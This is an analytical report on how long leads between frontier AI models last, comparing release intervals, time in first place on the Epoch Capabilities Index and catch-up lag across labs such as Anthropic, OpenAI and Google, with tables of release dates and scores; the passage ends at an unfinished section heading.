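# How long a lead between frontier AI models lasts, and what that does to the strategy of the labs

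## What a frontier model, a release and a lead are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write code, answer legal questions, summarize a report and operate a computer. A few companies, called labs, train these models. The labs now release new models so often that many observers think none of them can stay ahead for more than a few months. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as a release and what counts as a lead.

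As of December 2026, the leading models on general sale are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. All three came out between November 9 and 18, and *KI-Wirrwarr* (Schock, 2026) lists them at 65, 62 and 61 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Behind them are Meta with its Muse models, SpaceXAI with Grok, and the Chinese labs Moonshot (Kimi), Z.AI (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. Google's place near the top is recent, since Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among the labs on September 4, behind Moonshot and Z.AI.

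### From training to release

A model is a very large network of simple processing units. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, and training adjusts those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a lab runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the model, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has a broad store of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

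Post-training turns the base model into a product a lab can sell. The lab may train the model on examples from one field, such as radiology, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others, or do both. The reward can come from people who rate the answers, or from a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. The lab alternates between training and testing until the model meets its specification. Some labs also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation.

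Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a lab can instead put an existing base model through more post-training and sell the result under a new version number. The same review found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A list of releases therefore probably mixes new base models with reworked old ones, and outsiders often cannot tell which is which because labs publish little about how they build their most advanced systems.

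Before release, labs also run safety tests to check, among other things, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In 2025 several developers could not rule out the biological weapons risk, and added safeguards before they released their models. Such safeguards become part of the product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, many questions about biology and cybersecurity go to older, less capable models, so a customer who pays for Fable 5.2 does not always get an answer from it.

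"Release" can mean several things. A lab may keep a model for its own staff (an internal model), open it to selected users (a restricted release), or sell access to everyone (a public release). In early April 2026, Anthropic judged one of its Mythos models too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organizations. On June 9 it put a version with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September it was running both kinds of release at once. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as open to all and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Dating Anthropic's progress by the restricted release instead of the public one puts it about two months earlier, which is a large difference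 when leads last only months.

A lab can also publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the lab cannot recall it. The top-ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI are closed, which means the weights stay on computers that the lab controls or rents, and users send requests to them. Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models, led in September by GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The research institute Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

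### Scores and rankings

Saying that one model leads another requires measuring both, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A typical recent benchmark is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. SemiAnalysis made its 206 tasks with 14 specialist data companies, and they cover eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering.

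Artificial Analysis's index has a different leader, Fable 5.2. Rankings often disagree because models are good at different things, so with enough benchmarks to choose from, most labs can find one that they lead. In Anthropic's own comparison table, Fable 5.2 is ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on coding but behind it on a test of business workflows, by 51.4% to 53.9%.

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, which makes it harder to pick a flattering test. The two that matter here are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks. Someone still has to choose what goes into an index, and that choice can change which model ranks first. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index alone. Later that month, Artificial Analysis moved to a newer edition of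 one component test and added another test, after which Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points. Scores also shift between versions of an index, so the difference between that 53 and Fable 5.2's 65 in November is not a reliable measure of progress.

Leads vary in size as well as length. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $1.04 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. Fable 5 led, but it was probably not the better purchase for many buyers.

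These scores may also be a poor measure of useful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which models tend to do better on tests than in practice, in part because some have trained on the test questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard the institute sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of the ECI. A place at the top of an index is therefore much stronger evidence of a model's relative ability than of its worth to a customer.

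### How labs earn money

Labs sell access in two main ways. Individuals mostly pay a subscription, which for Claude has cost $20 to $200 a month, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Developers and companies mostly connect their own software to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading 200,000 tokens of documents and writing 20,000 tokens of analysis costs $2.40. Large customers can also sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate.

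Metered access usually carries no minimum commitment, so a company can move its spending to another lab without breaking a contract. Businesses account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports, based on the company's filing to go public, that more than 80% of current revenue came from models six months old or less. This doesn't show that customers often switch labs, because a customer who moves from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is still buying from Anthropic.

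### One claim, three questions

The claim under test is that no lead at the frontier lasts more than months. Axios wrote in April 2026, in *AI's endless game of thrones*, that the industry's leader changes "every few months". In its account, OpenAI looked unstoppable until the fall of 2025, then Google became the lab to beat, Anthropic took over by spring, and OpenAI closed in again with GPT-5.5. This is a fair summary of the mood, but the measure changes at each step. Google's lead is based on model performance and market share, Anthropic's on revenue from businesses, and OpenAI's return on benchmark scores.

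Figures for investors can be just as imprecise. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives benchmark leads a "six- to 12-month half-life". That could mean the time in which a lead shrinks by half, or the time by which half of all leads have ended, and checking each would require different data.

The usual point of comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations, that GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared and that competition has become much fiercer since. Both are plausible, but if GPT-4 was an outlier, its lead alone is weak evidence that leads used to last a year.

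It helps to split the claim into three questions, each with its own measure:

- Do releases come more often? The measure is the release interval, the number of days between one model release and the next, for one lab or for several together.
- Does first place change hands sooner? The measure is time in first place, the number of days that a model, or a lab through successive models, holds the top score on a stated index or benchmark.
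- Do rivals match a given level of ability sooner? The measure is the catch-up lag, the time between one developer reaching a level and another reaching it.

These are separate questions, though people tend to treat them as one. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose there are only two labs, North and South, and one index. North releases models that score 100 in January, 106 in July and 112 the next January. From then on it releases a model every month, each scoring one point higher than the last. South releases a model every six months throughout, and each matches the score North had six months earlier.

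| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| North's release interval | six months | one month |
| Time a North model stays in first place | six months | one month |
| Time North as a lab is in first place | all year | all year |
| South's catch-up lag | six months | six months |
| North's progress over the year | 12 points | 12 points |

North now makes the same yearly progress in smaller, more frequent releases. South is exactly as far behind as before, and North has stayed in first place throughout. But a journalist who followed only the top model would report that leads had fallen from six months to one.

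The measures can also change independently in other ways. If South cut its lag from six months to two, rivals would be catching up three times as fast, but North would still hold first place throughout. If each lab released a model only twice a year, with the two labs alternating every three months, and each new model beat the other lab's latest, first place would change hands every three months even though neither lab released often. A lab that brought out a dozen small, cheap models would raise the release count without advancing the frontier.

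Something like the first case has happened between countries. The top model has changed many times since 2023, but Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the ECI in that period came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

The answers matter to investors because a lab can owe billions for computing power while its customers remain free to leave, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. They matter to customers because a long contract may tie them to a model that a rival soon overtakes. Governments need to know how long a national lead would last after a decision to slow down. People who want time for safety work need to know the catch-up lag in particular, because it limits how long a leading lab can hold a model back for testing before a competitor has an equally capable one.

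## Counting releases: has the cycle shortened?

The release interval is the easiest of the three measures to compute, because it requires only a list of dates. Four counts go back to 2023 or earlier, and in each the interval has fallen to about a quarter of its former length. The interval itself varies widely between counts, from four to 51 days for 2026.

### The main counts

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives the longest intervals. It divides the years since 2022 into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. The leading labs released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. The analysts picked the models by what they take to be expert consensus, and they call the choice subjective. The labs also changed between eras. The 51-day average covers OpenAI and Anthropic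 together, but Anthropic does not appear in the charts for the reasoning era, when OpenAI and Google competed for the top scores.

An animated chart puts the average gap between major releases from OpenAI and Anthropic at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. The chart spread on X on September 22, 2026, and covers 42 major models the two companies have released since ChatGPT, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article neither lists the models nor explains what makes one "major", so the figures are hard to check. The chart's maker probably counted only five models in 2023, since 73 days is exactly a fifth of a year. The outlet's own tally for 2026 is similar, with eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in 265 days, or one every 19 days.

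Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models released by seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) between March 2023 and July 2026, treating models that a lab launched on the same day as one. The broadest count is Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which covers every public language model from ten labs, 223 since 2018. An AI search tool compiled it from a public tracker, and Keenable warns that it may contain errors.

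| Count | What it includes | Average interval in days |
|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues | Selected models from the leading labs | 213, 120, 51 (three eras) |
| Chart on X, via 新智元 | "Major" models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 73 (2023), 18 (2026) |
| Segreto | Flagships from seven labs | 38 (2023), 29 (2024), 14 (2025), 8 (2026 to mid-July) |
| Keenable | All public language models from ten labs | 17.4 (2023), 6.6 (2024), 4.3 (2025), 3.9 (2026 to July) |

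The combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic is 51 days in the first row and 18 in the second, although the two periods largely overlap. Most of that difference must come from which models are counted.

### One lab's dates under different rules

Anthropic is a good example because its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date every launch from June 2024 on. The company sells several sizes of model at once. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and Fable, which the company added in June 2026.

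When every variant is counted, the mean interval between Anthropic's releases fell from 61 days in 2024 to 25 days in 2026 (up to November 9). In 2024 Anthropic put new models on sale on five dates: March 4 (Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet), March 13 (Claude 3 Haiku), June 20 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), October 22 (an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet) and November 4 (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The intervals were 9, 99, 124 and 13 days. In 2026 there were twelve such dates, with eleven intervals spanning 277 days.

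The mean interval between Anthropic's flagship releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 days in 2026, counting only models that became the best it had on general sale. The 2024 flagships were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the October upgrade, with intervals of 108 and 124 days. The 2026 flagships were Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, then Fable 5, which Anthropic described as more capable than anything it had made generally available before, and then Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The intervals between them were 70, 42, 12, 84 and 69 days.

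| Rule | 2024 | 2026, to November 9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant, by date on sale | 61 days | 25 days | 2.4 times |
| Every variant, by date announced | 116 days | 25 days | 4.6 times |
| Best model only | 116 days | 55 days | 2.1 times |

The middle row is included because Anthropic announced its 2024 Haiku models alongside larger ones but put the Haiku models on sale 9 and 13 days later. Counting by announcement merges those dates and nearly doubles the interval for 2024. Anthropic has sped up under every counting rule, but the rule determines whether its pace is about twice as fast or more than four times as fast. Both figures are rough because 2024 provides only two or four intervals for comparison.

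Segreto puts the gap between Anthropic's flagship releases at 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. These figures match the announcement dates exactly if you count every size of Claude, including Haiku 4.5, so "flagship" here covers much more than Anthropic's best model.

Which models count as flagships is a matter of judgment. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. The strict rule excludes it, and the calculation above also excludes Opus 5.5, which is more debatable. Counting every Opus and Fable as a flagship lowers the 2026 figure from 55 days to 40. Including restricted releases matters less here. Adding Mythos Preview (April 7) lowers the every-variant mean from 25 days to 23.

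The mean gap between releases of the best models is 55 days, pulled down by the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The median is 69 days, and is probably the better guide to how long the best Claude typically stays the best.

These choices can reverse a trend. 新智元 also reports, without giving a source, that Anthropic's interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. Anthropic's own release dates give both numbers if Sonnet models are counted. The average is 46 days from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 4.8 in May, and 26 days from Fable 5 in June to Opus 5.5 in September. If 新智元 calculated them this way, it left out the 12-day gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Including that gap in the first period lowers its average to 39 days.

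A cleaner comparison assigns each interval to the half-year in which it ended, with data through November 9. On this basis, Anthropic released models faster in the second half of the year but replaced its best one more slowly. The interval between releases fell from 36 days to 22 when counting every variant on general sale, but rose from 49 days to 77 when counting only the best model.

### Variants and version numbers

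Most of the remaining disagreement between counts comes from small models and confusing names. OpenAI now sells its models in four sizes, named Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra from smallest to largest. OpenAI says a version number now reflects a model's order of release, its relationship to other releases and the size of the improvement (quoted in Willison, 2026), so a smaller model can have a higher number than a larger one. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on September 22. They add one to a count of flagship models and three to a count of all releases.

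In early November, LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counted 32 releases from OpenAI in 180 days, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic. Anthropic's own notes list ten new models in about the same period, including the restricted Mythos models. The tracker presumably counts many versions of one model separately, since its entries include names such as "GPT-6.1 Terra Pro" and "GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal".

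Counting by name can also miss releases. Anthropic kept the name when it upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and Willison recalls that developers began calling the new model 3.6. A count by name gives one interval of 249 days, from the original release in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Including the upgrade splits this into two intervals, of 124 and 125 days.

### Why more labs make the interval shorter

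An industry interval falls whenever someone adds a lab to the sample, even if no lab has sped up. This is because rates of release add. If one lab releases a model every *a* days and another every *b* days, the combined interval *D* follows from

1/*D* = 1/*a* + 1/*b*

If two labs each release a model every 60 days, a new model comes out every 30 days on average. With three labs at that pace, the average gap is 20 days, and with six it is 10.

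新智元's headline figure of a new flagship every six days comes from combining the releases of twelve developers. By the outlet's count, in the 265 days to September 22 Anthropic released a flagship every 33 days and OpenAI every 44, for a combined interval of 19 days. The other ten developers, all Chinese, released at least 28 flagships between them. Each averaged only about one every 95 days, but including them cuts the combined interval to about six days.

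Segreto makes the same point about the seven-lab figures, calling them "largely a composition effect". That is right about the length of the interval, since no single lab releases a flagship every eight days. It is less convincing about the change since 2024. Between 2024 and 2026 the seven-lab interval shrank by a factor of 3.6, while Anthropic's own shrank by a factor of 4 and OpenAI's by 2.9, so the two leaders sped up about as much as the industry figure suggests. Google's interval shortened at first, then widened again in the first half of 2026.

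### A flat total since late 2025

Releases may also have stopped accelerating, at least in total. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) counted major labs' releases in Artificial Analysis's catalog from November 2025 to August 2026 and found about 20 a month, with no upward trend. Keenable's count fits this reasonably well. The ten labs it covers released 55 models in 2024 and 84 in 2025, a rise of about half, but their pace through July implies about 94 for 2026, only 12% more.

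Tunguz's result does not contradict the longer counts. Segreto's drop from 14 days to eight compares the whole of 2025 with the first half of 2026, so most of it could have happened before November 2025. The total can also stay flat while the leading labs speed up and others slow down. And at 20 models a month, most of the catalog must be small or specialized variants, whose release dates are a poor measure of how often the best models change. Still, the result is a good reason not to extrapolate the 2023–2025 curve, and its nine months of data are about as long a run as anyone has since the curve appeared to bend.

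### Are only Anthropic and OpenAI speeding up?

On June 19, 2026, the business professor Mollick (2026) argued that if AI could improve itself even in a very limited way, labs with this ability should ship products and models more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the release pattern the next day, though whether AI is the cause is a separate question.

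SwiftAlerts counted the major publicly available models that each lab released from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. It left out minor updates so that labs couldn't raise their count by inflating version numbers. Anthropic had 13 releases, OpenAI 11, Google 8, Meta 7 and DeepSeek 5. Because a running total can only rise, SwiftAlerts also counted releases in each trailing four-quarter window. In the latest window, Anthropic had six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Over the full period, Anthropic's rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta stopped after Llama 4 in April 2025.

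SwiftAlerts concluded that two labs were accelerating and three were not, which supports Mollick. The finding is weakest for Google, which was nearly flat through 2025 but, in SwiftAlerts' words, "sprinted" in the second quarter of 2026. Its four releases are one fewer than OpenAI's five, and reclassifying a single model as major or minor would erase that difference. The stated list also ends at Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 had come out eleven days before the test.

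Google's next releases show how much the measured pace depends on which models are counted. In July, Google announced that it would release new models and updates almost monthly, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that by early September Google had released four of its Flash models, which are built to be fast and cheap. That works out to about 35 days between releases, close to Anthropic's pace. But Google released no flagship model in that period, and Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due in June, had still not appeared.

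Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, with an average of about 16 days between releases, and Artificial Analysis wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". Counting only generally available models would exclude at least Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened only to selected users in late October. Even so, Mollick's claim that no other lab was speeding up was already doubtful for Google in June and was out of date by November.

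It is too early to call Google's new pace a trend. Labs often release several sizes of a new generation close together, and counting releases over only that period makes any lab look fast. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 36 days in September and October, then released no new model for 33 days. Google would have to keep up roughly its autumn pace for another two or three quarters before its record resembled those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

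## Measuring how long a model stays in first place

More frequent releases shorten a lead only when a new model beats the current leader, and most new models do not. Measuring time in first place therefore requires both a score and a release date for every model. The ECI is the best source of scores for this because it puts models from early 2023 to the present on one scale. On this index, the typical leading model since GPT-4 has stayed in first place for about seven weeks. That figure has hardly changed since early 2024, and labs have often held first place for much longer than any one of their models.

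### How Epoch AI builds the index

No single benchmark covers the whole period. Every leading model now scores close to full marks on the tests that separated the models of 2023, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of today's hard tests. Epoch AI links the tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Models from neighboring years have taken many of the same tests, so Epoch AI can compare old models with new ones through the models in between.

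Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula at the center of the index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

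The same arithmetic converts a lead in ECI into a difference in expected benchmark scores. On a benchmark of difficulty 169, GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 169, should score 50%. Claude Fable 5.2, with an ECI of 174, should score 74% if the slope is 0.21 and 60% if it is 0.08. Claude 3 Opus's 0.3-point lead over GPT-4 changes the expected score by less than two percentage points with either slope.

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only the benchmark scores. The formula depends on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would stretching the scale if the slopes shrank to match. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10%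 and 90% to be included in the index. Epoch also leaves out leaderboards such as WebDev Arena, whose chess-style ratings do not fit a scale from 0 to 1.

In the autumn of 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates its capability scores. It used to gauge the error in them by refitting the index on hundreds of resampled copies of the data. It now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, with a probability attached to each value. The published score is the average of that range. Epoch made the change to get better-justified error estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. It also reports that the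 switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. That is small compared with the 48 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, but several leads have been smaller than one point.

The formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch records perfect scores as 99.9%. With a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would correspond to 22. A model's other scores reduce the effect of this choice, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index is still sensitive to it. The problem is probably worst at the top of the ranking, because the best models get the most perfect scores.

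### Every stay since GPT-4

In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 had led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median for the leaders after GPT-4 was about seven weeks. Readers can check these figures against the table of record-setting models that Epoch AI published in September. Each lead below runs from one record to the next, and Fable 5's ends with the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1.

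| Model | Lab | Took first place | Points above previous leader | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 14, 2023 | – | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Feb 29, 2024 | 0.32 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Apr 9, 2024 | 1.10 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | 1.19 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Jun 20, 2024 | 1.20 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 12, 2024 | 6.64 | 96 |
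| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 17, 2024 | 6.03 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Mar 31, 2025 | 1.96 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | 2.43 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 10, 2025 | 0.45 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | 2.49 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 7, 2025 | 0.29 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 18, 2025 | 2.77 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | 2.01 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 5, 2026 | 1.15 | 28 |
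| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 5, 2026 | 2.33 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 23, 2026 | 3.16 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 9, 2026 | 0.77 | 84 |

The median of the sixteen stays from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro is 48 days, which confirms Epoch's seven weeks. The one discrepancy is o1, which led for 104 days instead of 98 because the September table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 31, 2025, while the July figure implies March 25. Epoch's remark that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more is true only with the March 25 date.

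Stays in first place have not been getting shorter. The first eight after GPT-4 have a median of 47.5 days, and the next eight have a median of 48. Over the same period, the time between Anthropic's new best models fell by about half, and OpenAI sped up too. Faster releases have not shortened the stays because few releases set a record. Only four did between January and the end of August 2026. Long stays did become rarer, and the mean fell from 58 days to 46, but most of that drop comes from o1-mini and o1, which each beat the previous leader by six points or more.

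The claim that models now lose first place much faster depends almost entirely on GPT-4's long lead. Epoch does not score models from before 2023 on its public index, but based on provisional estimates, it thinks long leads were unlikely then too.

The median stay in first place is 48 days with or without OpenAI's five record-setting "Pro" models, which use more computing power on each question and cost more to use. Excluding them lengthens o3's stay to 113 days and GPT-5's to 103.

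### First place by lab

When a lab's new model takes first place from one of its own older models, the older model's stay ends but the lab's continues. This happened in eight of the sixteen changes of leader between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. Counting consecutive leading models from the same lab as one stay therefore gives much longer stays.

| Lab | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mar 14, 2023 | Feb 29, 2024 | 352 |
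| Anthropic | Feb 29, 2024 | Apr 9, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | Apr 9, 2024 | Jun 20, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Jun 20, 2024 | Sep 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | Sep 12, 2024 | Mar 31, 2025 | 200 |
| Google | Mar 31, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Nov 18, 2025 | Dec 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | Jun 9, 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Jun 9, 2026 | Sep 3, 2026 | 86 |

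From February 29, 2024 to June 9, 2026, OpenAI held first place for 668 of 831 days, or 80%. Anthropic held it for 15% and Google for 5%. OpenAI had three spells in first place of six or seven months each, separated only by two Google leads of 16 and 23 days.

The ECI results are hard to reconcile with Axios' account, which is based partly on revenue and market share and has Google leading in the fall of 2025 and Anthropic by spring. On the ECI, Google's fall lead lasted just over three weeks, and OpenAI led in April. However, the ECI table leaves out the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have had the strongest model before June.

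### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

OpenAI has led less consistently since then. Fable 5 stayed first until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Fable 5.1 led for two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Epoch's early scores as 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 still led Astra by 167 to 164.

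Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A month later, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra and Opus 5.5 were tied for first place at 169, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 at 166. Five models from three labs were therefore within three points of each other. Fable 5.2 broke the tie on November 9 with a score of 174, five points above the old record and the largest jump since o1.

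Astra held first place for 67 days, or 19 counting only the days it was there alone. Adding the stays of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Astra (counted as 67 days) to the earlier ones raises the median from 48 days to 49.

Fable 5.2's time in first place is harder to measure. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, and Hong says the two models top the ECI, which could mean that they are tied or that they rank first and second. As of December 5, Fable 5.2 has led or shared the lead for 26 days, but it may have held first place alone for only about a week.

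The change is clearer when counted by lab. OpenAI held first place alone for at most a few weeks of the 179 days from June 9 to December 5, compared with four fifths of the previous two years. Six months is about as long as one of OpenAI's earlier spells in first place, so this could be a lasting change or just a similar spell for Anthropic.

### How many of these leads are real?

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's 352 days in first place by scoring 126.51 against 126.19. Their 90% intervals overlap heavily (122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus, 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4), so the scores don't show which model was better. GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch's table dates to January 25, 2024, had already come within about 0.2 points of GPT-4. With a slightly different set of benchmarks, GPT-4 could have lost first place to GPT-4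 Turbo after 317 days, or kept it for longer than 352.

A ranking can still be reliable when the models' intervals overlap. If two models took the same tests, some of the errors affect both scores and cancel out in a comparison. The confidence that Astra beats Fable 5.1 is 99%, for example, even though the two were only about three points apart and the intervals for leading models in the September table are about six points wide. That implies that the error on the difference has a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points, in which case a one-point lead would be real about 78% of the time and a two-point lead about 94%. These percentages are rough, because the published scores are rounded and the error differs from pair to pair. They are probably too high for models from 2023 and 2024, which have wider intervals.

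Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds benchmarks or models, which can change past scores and rankings. In the July version of the data, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00. By September, the scores were 161.71 and 162.48, which put Fable 5 ahead although neither model had changed. Under the July order, GPT-5.5 Pro would probably have stayed first until Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. It would then have led for 131 days instead of 47, the longest stay since GPT-4, and OpenAI would have been the leading lab for 264 days instead of 180. Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between Epoch's early scoring and late October.

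One remedy is to count a model as taking first place only if it beats the current holder by a minimum margin. The table applies this rule to the September scores, up to and including Fable 5. The medians cover completed stays after GPT-4.

| Minimum margin | Leaders after GPT-4 | GPT-4's stay | Median stay since |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 352 days | 48 days |
| 1 point | 13 | 392 days | 52.5 days |
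| 2 points | 9 | 426 days | 99.5 days |
| 3 points | 8 | 464 days | 84 days |

If a new model must lead by at least one point to take first place, the typical stay is still about seven weeks. If it must lead by two or three points, the typical stay is about three months, and first place has changed hands half as often. Epoch expected several stays to "lengthen moderately" if only significant changes counted. The typical stay roughly doubles, which is more than moderate, but with only seven or eight completed stays, one borderline case can change the median a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses the two-point threshold by 0.04 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro clears it by 0.01.

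The effect on labs is larger. A two-point margin removes both of Anthropic's leads in 2024 and Google's in the spring of 2025. OpenAI then holds first place for 980 days straight, from March 2023 until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A three-point margin restores Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead and removes Gemini 3 Pro's instead. The 980 days is an upper-end estimate because the rule favors whoever is already in front: a challenger that is 1.9 points better doesn't count as the new leader. It still seems a fairer description of those years than a lead that changed hands every few weeks.

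### The same months on another index

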